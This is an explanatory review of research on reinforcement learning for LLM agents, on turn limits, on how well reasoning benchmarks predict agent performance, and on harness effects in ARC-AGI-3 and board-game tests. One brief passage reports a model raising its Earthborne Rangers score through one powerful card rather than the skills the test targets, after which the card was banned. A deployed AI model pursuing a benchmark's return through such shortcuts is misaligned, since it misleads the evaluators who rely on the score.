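A model's success rate can rise because it solves new problems or because it solves familiar ones more reliably. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two with pass@(k,T), a version of pass@N that counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds within $T$ turns. On single-answer mathematics, a model without reinforcement learning usually catches up with a trained one as $k$ grows, which suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent.

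Zhai and colleagues trained a 7B model to answer questions with a search tool and tested it on 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. With a single attempt at each question, the trained model was slightly worse than the original, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%. With 64 attempts at each question, it solved 81 questions, compared with 77 for the original.

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve five questions that the original could not, but it failed one that the original could solve. This difference could easily be chance. The reinforcement-trained model differed more clearly from a version given supervised fine-tuning on expert searches for the same 200 training problems, which solved only 73 of the questions. Nine questions were solvable only by the reinforcement-trained model, and one only by the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also made the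 model repetitive. In 64 attempts at a question, the fine-tuned model produced about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

### Better episodes without better actions

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same measure in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* and then looked at single actions. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, mainly with GRPO. The tasks included Frozen Lake without slipping, tool use, database queries and a coding task in which the model submits a program and revises it based on which tests fail. The trained models beat the originals at every number of attempts up to 128.

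This lead depended on having enough turns. The table shows how often the 4B model succeeded at least once in eight attempts with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit. The prompt always stated how many turns remained.

| Task (full limit) | Quarter: untrained | Quarter: trained | Full: untrained | Full: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (70 turns) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
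| Coding (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Tool use (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

For the 8B model on the coding task, limiting the turns to a quarter changed a 10-point lead into an 11-point deficit. Some Frozen Lake maps and tool tasks are impossible in so few turns, but a perfect programmer could solve every coding task on the first submission, so impossible tasks can't explain the coding reversal.

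Wang and Ammanabrolu's programming results are consistent with this. With a limit of 10 tool calls, their trained model and the original both scored 3%, but with a limit of 40, the trained model scored 22% and the original 4%. However, their models were also trained under these different limits, and the higher limit came with room for longer text.

### Measuring a single action exactly

Zhu and colleagues next compared the two 4B models in the same states. They collected equal numbers of states from each model's episodes, sampled 16 actions from each model in every state, and averaged the quality of those actions. In the coding task, they measured an action's quality as the share of tests that the submitted program passed. In Frozen Lake, they used the exact Q-value, computed by dynamic programming over the remaining turns with a discount factor of 0.95.

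Suppose the player is four moves from the goal and has plenty of turns left. A move towards the goal has a Q-value of $0.95^3=0.857$. Bumping into the edge wastes a turn and has a value of $0.95^4=0.815$, a step away from the goal has $0.95^5=0.774$, and a step into a hole has 0. If only four turns remain, the bump and the step away are also worth 0, because the player can no longer reach the goal in time.

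The trained model made better choices than the original in only 42.8% of the Frozen Lake states and 46.8% of the coding states, and its choices were no better on average. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole episodes rose by 0.33, but the average quality of single submissions on a fixed set of states fell by 0.10.

Training did help the model recover from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues created error states in Frozen Lake by forcing a move away from the goal, and in the coding task by having a smaller model damage the program. The trained model then chose better actions than the original in 65.7% of the Frozen Lake states and 67.3% of the coding states. It went on to succeed in 51.3% of Frozen Lake episodes (38.6% for the original) and 38.5% of coding episodes (22.9% for the original). In tool use, it corrected a failed call on the next turn 41.4% of the time, compared with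 27.2% for the original. Its actions were also better late in an episode than early.

A forced wrong turn in Frozen Lake only moves the player to another square, where the map is no harder to read. But the prompt now contains a mistake, and in the running-sum task, mistakes in the history led models to make more. Training on whole episodes may teach a model to ignore its earlier errors.

### How the return can rise while actions get worse

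The reward in these experiments also helps explain the result. Standard training gives a success on turn 60 the same reward as a success on turn 10, so it doesn't favor faster solutions, whereas the Q-values penalize delay through the discount factor. A model that takes detours but avoids holes can therefore succeed more often and still score lower on single actions. When the turn limit is tight, the detours make it run out of turns and fail.

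Better recovery can also outweigh more frequent errors, as the two-state model of recovery shows. If training raises the per-step chance of an error from 10% to 12% but doubles the per-step chance of recovery, from 20% to 40%, the trained model is on track less often after one step (88% compared with 90%). Over a long episode, however, it is on track 77% of the time instead of 67%.

The count of states also doesn't measure the same thing as the return. For each model, half the states came from the other model's episodes, and the percentages give a trivial difference the same weight as a fatal one. The coding measure is also limited because a program that fails may still help locate the bug.

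"Better" can therefore mean a higher return with a generous limit, a higher return with a tight one, or better choices in given states, and a trained model can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. For an agent that can retry freely, the relevant measure is the return with a generous limit. An agent that makes payments or deletes records may be unable to recover from a mistake, so a decline in the quality of its individual actions matters.

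### Likely actions, unlikely episodes

Zhu and colleagues also examined how much training had changed the model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they measured how unlikely each action was under the original model, using the negative logarithm of its probability. The average was 12.2 for the trained model's actions and 10.3 for the original's, with a large overlap. The original model might therefore also have taken most of the trained model's actions.

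For whole episodes, they added up the logarithms of the probability ratio between the two models:

$$\text{LLR}=\sum_t\big[\log\pi_{\text{trained}}(r_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{original}}(r_t\mid h_t)\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the full reply, including its reasoning. This total reached about 228 for the trained model's successful episodes and 26 for the original's. Small differences at each step multiply over an episode, so the original model would almost never produce the whole sequence, even though each action is plausible. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is how training can add new successes without improving single actions.

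A positive total such as the 228 is expected, because on average over all its episodes, a model gives its own text at least as high a log-probability as any other model does. The total also counts changes in the wording of the reasoning, even when they lead to the same action. The 26 is more informative, because the original model's own episodes would average zero or less if they had not been selected for success. Training evidently made those successful episodes more likely.

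### Training with varied limits

If generous turn limits lead a model to delay unnecessarily, training with tighter ones should help. Zhu and colleagues propose *BudgetMix*, which gives each group of episodes a random limit between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns. The prompt states the limit, and an episode that runs out of turns earns no reward.

Averaged over both model sizes, four tasks and three algorithms, BudgetMix beat standard training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. With all the turns, the two performed about equally. On the coding task with a quarter of the turns, the 4B model succeeded 34.0% of the time untrained, 29.2% after standard training and 38.1% after BudgetMix. BudgetMix also improved the quality of the model's individual actions.

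Rewarding good actions directly also worked in Frozen Lake, where the exact Q-values are available. GiGPO worked there too. It can compare actions taken from the same square, and the model it trained chose better actions than the original model, even in ordinary states. GiGPO had the same weakness as GRPO in coding and tool use, where exact states rarely recur and nobody can compute the Q-values. The decline in the quality of single actions therefore comes from rewarding only the outcome under a generous limit, and other forms of reinforcement learning can avoid it.

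### Reaching a good position and finishing from it

In *Reach or Solve?*, Liu and Qian (2026) found that a model chose better actions in at least some states after reinforcement learning. They let one model start an episode and another finish it from an exact copy of the position and history. Their main test used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent might have to cook some food and put it on a table. They compared a fine-tuned 7B model with a version also trained with reinforcement learning.

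The handover came when the task was exactly two actions from completion, and the second model had only those two actions. If model $W$ reaches such a position with probability $A_W$ and model $R$ then finishes with probability $C_{W,R}$, the success rate is

$$J(W,R)=A_W\,C_{W,R}.$$

The reinforcement-trained model reached these positions about six times as often. It also finished more often when started from identical copies of them, with no time to recover from a mistake, so its single actions from these positions were better. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that the advantage appears late in an episode, though they compared it with a model that had no fine-tuning.

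Because the two probabilities multiply, improving one increases the gain from improving the other. Suppose the fine-tuned model reaches a good position in 10% of episodes and finishes 40% of those, while both rates are 60% for the reinforcement-trained model. Having the reinforcement-trained model finish instead of the fine-tuned one adds 2 percentage points to the success rate if the fine-tuned model starts, and 12 if the reinforcement-trained model starts. Liu and Qian found the same pattern in ALFWorld and, with a different handover rule, in travel planning with models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

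### Does a stronger starting model gain more?

Studies that train two model sizes in the same way differ on which size gains more. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* covers travel planning, and *ReToolSQL* (2026) covers database queries with two Gemma 4 models. The table adds the other experiments' success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Points gained: smaller, larger |
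|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | 3B: 14% → 75% | 7B: 42% → 89% | 61, 47 |
| SciWorld | 3B: 1% → 23% | 7B: 2% → 51% | 22, 49 |
| TextWorld, simple | 1.5B: 15% → 80% | 7B: 65% → 98% | 65, 33 |
| TextWorld, harder | 1.5B: 1% → 59% | 7B: 28% → 72% | 58, 44 |
| Travel planning | 1.5B: 7% → 33% | 7B: 20% → 63% | 26, 43 |
| Database queries | E4B: 65% → 68% | 31B: 72% → 74% | 3, 2 |
| Frozen Lake, eight attempts | 4B: 62% → 72% | 8B: 59% → 78% | 11, 20 |

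The larger model finished ahead in every row, but it gained more from training in only three. This is partly a ceiling effect, since the 7B model could gain at most 35 points on the simple TextWorld quest. Training removed 94% of its failures, compared with 76% of the 1.5B model's.

The way GRPO learns suggests another reason. A group of episodes teaches the model nothing if all of them succeed or all of them fail. With a success rate of $p$ and eight episodes per group, the chance of a useful group is

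$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8,$$

which is 8% for $p=0.01$, 57% for $p=0.1$ and 99% for $p=0.5$, and falls again as $p$ approaches 1. A stronger start should therefore help most on tasks where the weaker model almost never succeeds. Partial rewards soften this effect, because two failed episodes can then have different scores.

The travel-planning results fit this account. Without preparation, even the 7B model made an acceptable plan only 0.1% of the time, so all the models first imitated about 1,200 successful examples. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes this preparation as a common solution to the same problem. A 3B model that then practised only on hard requests reached 25.9%, while one that practised on a mixture of easy and hard requests reached 49.9%. Small models also needed more help from the training method. Algorithms designed to explore more raised the 1.5B model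 from 30% to about 37% but lowered the 7B model from 63% to 58%.

Newer methods can favour larger models too. *EnvACE* (2026) also trains the model to predict how the environment will respond, and its advantage over ordinary GRPO was larger for an 8B model than for a smaller one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which size gained more depended on the algorithm. Averaged over their four tasks with the full turn limit, GRPO added about 11 points to the 8B model and 9 to the 4B model, while GiGPO added about 6 to the 8B model and 10 to the 4B model.

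## Do models that score higher on reasoning tests also act better?

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing about a model, such as its size or training, and measured the effect on its decisions. Another approach is to check whether, among many finished models, those with the best reasoning scores also do best at tasks with many steps. This can't show which difference between the models matters, but it covers far more models and tasks than a single experiment.

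### A common ranking

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 tests rank the same models. The tests cover mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills. Its measure was Spearman's rank correlation. If $n$ models have taken both tests, with no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

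The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for two tests from the same category and 0.68 for tests from different categories. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.73 means that the model that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about 77% of the time. The two tests agree on the better model 80% of the time within a category and 75% across categories, so a coding test predicts which of two models will score higher on a mathematics test nearly as well as another mathematics test does.

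Epoch AI uses this agreement to combine many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that a model's score on each test follows an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(C-D)}},$$

where $C$ is the model's general capability, $D$ is the test's difficulty and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. A statistical fit finds all these values together from the scores. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

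Models that scored higher on the index could also complete longer tasks. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of this horizon. By that rule, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to four doublings, or tasks 16 times as long.

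### What one number misses

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns that the single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the best such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and similar: 0.30 for a set of hard science questions, 0.28 for mock olympiad mathematics, 0.27 for the BALROG collection of games, and 0.23 for fixing real software bugs. In this dataset, then, playing games depends on general capability about as much as solving olympiad problems does.

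The second component is much weaker, but it separates agent tasks from other tests. Its weights are positive for simulated office work (0.42), two computer-use tests (0.37 and 0.35) and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). They are negative for two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark (−0.26). Among models with the same general capability, the better agents therefore tended to be worse at advanced mathematics and vision. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

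This pattern is only borderline significant. Many models had not taken every test, and the analysis filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may strengthen patterns already in the data.

The first component also has two possible explanations. A single ability could help models succeed at very different tasks, or developers could be training their models separately for every task customers want. Test scores would rise together in both cases. But in the second case, improving a model's mathematics would do little to improve its play, even if mathematics scores predict play well across existing models.

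### Wide and narrow groups of models

The size of a correlation also depends on which models take the tests. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is its general capability plus independent noise, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. If general capability has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points across the models, the correlation between the tests is

$$r=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+5^2}.$$

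| Models compared | Spread in capability ($\sigma$) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Several generations | 15 points | 0.90 |
| Similar models from one year | 3 points | 0.26 |

Capability affects the scores in the same way in both rows. The correlation is lower in the second row only because the models differ so little that noise determines much of their order. In Epoch AI's data, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other tests.

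Small samples add further uncertainty. If the true correlation were 0.26, the correlation measured across 12 models would still be negative about one time in five.

This helps to explain a result that seems to contradict Epoch AI's. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) took published scores for 12 models, mostly from 2025, and compared general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding with agent tests of software repair, command-line work and customer service. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models with almost the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, differed by 30 points in the share of software bugs they fixed. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on a test of school mathematics but fixed about as many bugs as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which both scored above 92.

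Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on the knowledge and mathematics tests, which is the narrow case in the table. Their scores on the agent tests varied much more, ranging from around 20 to over 60 on software repair.

The two sets of scores also come from different stages of training. The general scores come from *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. The agent scores come from the same models after further training to follow instructions and, in some cases, to act as agents. Two base models with equal scores can receive very different further training. The result therefore shows that a base model's general scores are a poor guide to how well the finished agent performs, but not that reasoning and acting are unrelated in finished models.

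Qin and colleagues built a better early test by turning records of successful agent runs into questions. The model reads a run up to some step and picks the best next plan or writes the next command. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the number of bugs the finished models fixed. Training data seemed to matter more than size. Qwen3-4B scored 38.8 on the software questions, while the similarly sized SmolLM3-3B scored 24.3.

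### Predicting agents from short questions

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of the idea of a common ranking. The researchers took 14 finished models from the same period, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and tried to use each model's answers to single questions to predict how well it would do as an agent. The questions came from 19 existing tests with almost 60,000 items in total.

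The method leaves out one model at a time:

1. Using the other 13 models, a program looks for questions that rank the models in the same order as the agent test does. It also favours questions that capture the main differences between models across the whole pool.
2. It keeps 100 questions and fits a linear formula that turns a model's results on them into an agent score.
3. It applies the formula to the model that it left out.

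Song and colleagues repeated this for all 14 models and four agent tests. In one test, GAIA, agents search for information and use tools. The other three are software tasks: fixing bugs, fixing bugs whose reports include images, and writing tests that expose a bug.

| Agent test | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
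| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |

Performance on short questions can therefore predict a good deal about how models perform as agents, even among similar models. The predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest average error but ranked the models least accurately, probably because the models' actual scores were close together. If so, guessing the average score for every model would also give a small error.

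The selected questions may test skills that the agent doesn't use. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions that best predicted scores on it involved images, including visual puzzles. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the strongest models, while most of the models could already answer the coding questions. Training a model on visual puzzles would presumably raise its predicted score without helping it fix more bugs.

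With only 14 models, the results also depend on statistical details. The method repeatedly resamples the agent tasks to keep the formula from overfitting to one set. Without this step, the average correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.66, and the one for SWE-bench Verified from 0.67 to 0.39. Song and colleagues also warn that the formula may fail for new kinds of models.

All 14 models used the same harness for the agent tests, which makes the comparison fairer but hides the large variation that comes from the choice of harness.

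### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, tests both reasoning and acting, which allows an unusually direct comparison. In ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions, also played on a grid of coloured cells. The player has to discover by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. To score 100%, a model must complete every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

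Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that no leading model scored above 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The same model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes what went wrong when two slightly older models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, played 160 games. They often saw what an action did without working out the rule behind it, or mistook the game for a familiar one such as Tetris or Breakout. Finishing a level could also mislead them. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and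 matching shapes, but the model kept the wrong theory and never recovered.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of GPT-5.6's trouble to the harness, so these failures may not reflect an inability to learn from experience. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

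OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries. Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness called Schema, in which the model writes the rules of the game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. All three results are for the same model on the public games:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
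| Reasoning kept, old text summarised | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.4% |

OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI's settings also cut the amount of text the model wrote to about a sixth. The Schema result had an advantage over the others because games that scored below 80 got a second run at higher reasoning effort, and the better score counted. Anyone can also study the public games while designing a harness. Even so, changes outside the model raised scores from far below the human average to close to the maximum.

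### More reasoning or better memory?

Newer models do much better even with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, using results from September 2026 on games that are not public. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between actions and summarises long histories.

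| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score in the standard setup, but effort made almost no difference in the adapted setup. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct the game before each move, and extra effort helps with that. If the harness preserves the reasoning, the model can work out the rules once and keep using them. This would not explain why no reasoning did better than low effort in the standard setup.

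Testing only the standard setup would therefore suggest that longer reasoning greatly improves play, while testing only the adapted setup would show no effect. The lack of effect in the adapted setup is partly due to a ceiling, since scores cannot exceed 100%.

At maximum effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, it learned new games faster than people. But the games have fixed rules, clear goals and no randomness, so they leave out some of the difficulties of practical work.

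The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7% in ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that does not separate the two setups. On the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) gives its score as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and GPT-6.2 Astra's as 70.3% in another post from that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A model's general capability score is the same whichever harness it runs in, so it can't predict differences that come from the harness.

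### Learning a board game by practice

A single game of ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn within one episode, while Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests whether it improves over many. Models played part of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. This part has 21 objectives and takes a person two to four hours. Models played it 10 or 30 times in a row and could take notes. Only the last fifth of their games counted.

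In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve with practice and stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives. The newest models scored higher than those of a year earlier because they played better from the first game, not because they learned more from practice.

The models made two main kinds of mistake. The first was tactical. Dangers in the game remove cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round to dangers, about halfway between a random player (3.5) and an expert (about 0.6). But their days lasted 7.7 rounds, which is only a quarter of the way from a random player's 5.3 to an expert's 15.

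The second was a lack of exploration. Players build a deck before each game, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Decks fall into 32 broad types, but models used their most-used type in at least half of their practice games, and some never tried another. This resembles the greedy behaviour of models in bandit tasks.

Newer models overtook these results within months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-6 Astra and other leading models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best human players. The human scores come from 13 participants who played under similar conditions.

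Models have also begun to benefit from practice. Epoch AI measures this by having a model play eight practice games and then two scored games. It compares the better of the two scores with the model's better score from two games played without practice. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

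The harness affects scores here too. When the history grows too long, the system replaces it with a summary. Epoch AI tested two settings for when this happens. Summarising earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. An outside audit concluded that the test may measure learning but doesn't bring out models' full abilities. The flat scores in July may therefore partly reflect how models had to manage their notes and history.

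GPT-6 Astra's first results also show that a model can get a high return without relying on the skills a test is meant to measure. Much of its improvement came from a card that lets the player avoid most fatigue and travel problems. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games played without it.

### Games with known best moves

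ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers compare models with people, while *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) compares them with perfect play. Its test, PlyBench, uses simple two-player games in which a program can compute or approximate the best moves. Rada and Lisý sorted nine models into three tiers by their results on public benchmarks, so the test roughly checks how well general scores predict play.

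In tic-tac-toe, nobody can beat a perfect opponent, so a draw is the best possible result. Each model played 100 games against one:

| Tier | Draws in 100 games | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | GPT-5 nano 76, GPT-OSS 120B 80, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 91 | 82 |
| Intermediate | GPT-5 mini 84, Qwen 3.5 122B 90, Gemini 3 Flash 99 | 91 |
| Frontier | GLM-5.2 91, GPT-5.4 96, Gemini 3.1 Pro 100 | 96 |

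Models in higher tiers played better on average, but the tiers overlapped. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from the lowest tier, did as well as GLM-5.2, from the highest. The Google model did best in every tier, so a model's developer helped predict its performance even within a tier.

The number of draws fits the error formula for tasks in which one mistake causes failure. In positions where some moves were better than others, GPT-5 nano chose a best move 88% of the time. Based on the published intervals, there were probably about two such positions per game. The chance of choosing correctly in both would be $0.88^2$, or 77%, and the model drew 76 games.

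Connect Four takes longer and requires more planning. The three frontier models won every game against a random player. They then played a program that evaluates moves by simulating random games from each position, which is strong but occasionally makes mistakes. Each model played it ten times and never won. The models lasted only about ten moves each on average, whereas perfect play continues for at least twenty. With no wins in 30 games, their average win rate is probably below 10%. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

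Rada and Lisý also checked whether the models were just recalling familiar positions. In one disguised version of tic-tac-toe, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Arranging the numbers in a magic square turns this into ordinary tic-tac-toe. A harder version adds 5 to every number. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose a best move 99% of the time in the harder version, although tic-tac-toe appeared by name in only a quarter of its reasoning traces. GPT-5 nano fell from 88% to 79%. Some models can therefore work out good moves in an unfamiliar form of the game, while others depend more on how the game is presented.

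Rada and Lisý helped a weaker player, GPT-5 nano, by giving it a memory of past games. After each game, the model commented on each of its moves and turned the comments into general rules for later games. It drew 86.8% of its games with this memory, compared with 81.8% when it stored only moves and results. With an early version of the memory system, it drew none, mostly because its moves were illegal or the harness could not read them.

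### The right order but the wrong level

In the ARC Prize table, 19 recent models have scores on both the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the games of ARC-AGI-3, which allows a direct test of how well reasoning predicts acting. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.89. It falls to about 0.8 among the nine models with the best puzzle scores and 0.56 among the other ten, as expected when the range of scores is narrower. The mixture of harnesses may explain some of the agreement between the two rankings and some of the differences.

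Yet a puzzle score gives little idea of how well a model will play. These three models all used the standard setup:

| Model | Puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Games (ARC-AGI-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra is only 2.5 points ahead of GPT-5.6 on the puzzles but 55 points ahead in the games. A single underlying capability could produce both gaps, because the ECI relates capability to test scores with an S-shaped curve. Suppose that a puzzle test has a difficulty of 150, a game test has a difficulty of 165, and both curves have a slope of $k=0.3$. A model with a capability of 158 would score 92% on the puzzles and 11% on the games, while a model at 172 would score almost 100% and 89%. The same increase in capability adds 8 points to the puzzle score and 78 to the game score. A model that scores 92% on puzzles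 and 8% on games may therefore be no weaker at acting than at reasoning, because the games may be harder.

The curve can't explain why Claude Opus 5 scored lower than GPT-5.6 on the puzzles but four times as high in the games. Reasoning effort doesn't explain it either. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 played the games at high effort, and at that setting it scored only 88.3% on the puzzles. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra also scored two points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the puzzles but almost nine points lower in the games. Both cases match the second component that Epoch AI found in older models. Two pairs are weak evidence, but developers seem to differ in how good their models are at acting for a given level of reasoning.

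A general score is therefore a good guide to which of two models will act better when they are far apart in capability. It is less reliable when they are close, especially if they come from different developers. It is a poor guide to how well either will do in a new task, because that depends on the harness and on the difficulty of the task, which is unknown until someone has tested several models on it.

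## Why do gains on reasoning tests not always carry over to acting?

Reasoning scores help predict which models will act better, but a mathematics exam and a game differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what makes acting harder. A better test presents the same problems in two forms, one with the facts in the prompt and one where the model has to find them.

### School mathematics with the facts hidden

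In *GSM-Agent*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such a test from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They separated each problem's question from its facts, then had a language model turn each fact into a document, such as a receipt or an inventory log. They put all 32,315 documents in one database. The model being tested sees only the question, for example how much more Kelly paid than Becky in May 1990. It can search the database, which returns five documents at a time, and request more results. Answering that question requires six documents about prices, purchases and discounts.

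The problems are easy when the prompt contains the documents, partly because the researchers kept only problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve that way. When models had to search for the documents, GPT-5's accuracy fell by about 33 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3's by up to 80, which implies that both had scored close to 100% with the documents provided.

| Model | Correct | Tool calls per problem | Found every document | Calls that returned to an earlier topic |
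|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% | 17% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56% | 7.4 | 42% | 16% |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 5.4 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13% | 2.1 | 9% | 4% |

The last column comes from grouping the documents into 250 topics and matching each search to the nearest one. A search counts as a return if the model had searched that topic before and then left it. In the Kelly problem, o3 searched the financial records for a "ledger" and missed the document it needed. Two searches later, it returned to those records with different wording and found the record of Becky's discount.

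Models that returned more often were more accurate. A return takes at least three calls, so models that stop after one or two searches will almost automatically have a low return rate. But the models rank in much the same order in episodes that covered at least three topics, where returns made up 30% of o3's calls and 8% of Llama 4 Scout's.

Making a model return more often did not reliably help. When the harness told Kimi K2 to continue each time it tried to stop, its calls rose from 5 to 25 per problem and its share of returns from 12% to 32%. It found every document in 44% of problems instead of 24%, yet its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. The researchers also gave models a "revisit" tool, which was the ordinary search with an added instruction to go back to earlier queries. Kimi K2 scored 46% both with this tool and with one that only prompted it to think. Qwen3-235B did benefit,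 rising from 19% to 46% with the revisit tool and to 38% with the thinking tool. Returning may therefore be partly a sign that a model notices what it has not yet found.

### What training on mathematics and logic improves

Training a model to reason about one subject does not always make it better at other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually improved on other subjects too, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at tasks that require little reasoning.

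The models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with each method on the same mathematics problems. Fine-tuning trained it to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. Reinforcement learning had it generate its own solutions and rewarded correct answers.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Planning questions only | Tasks with little reasoning |
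|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 10.7 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 68.6 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 65.4 | 53.2 |

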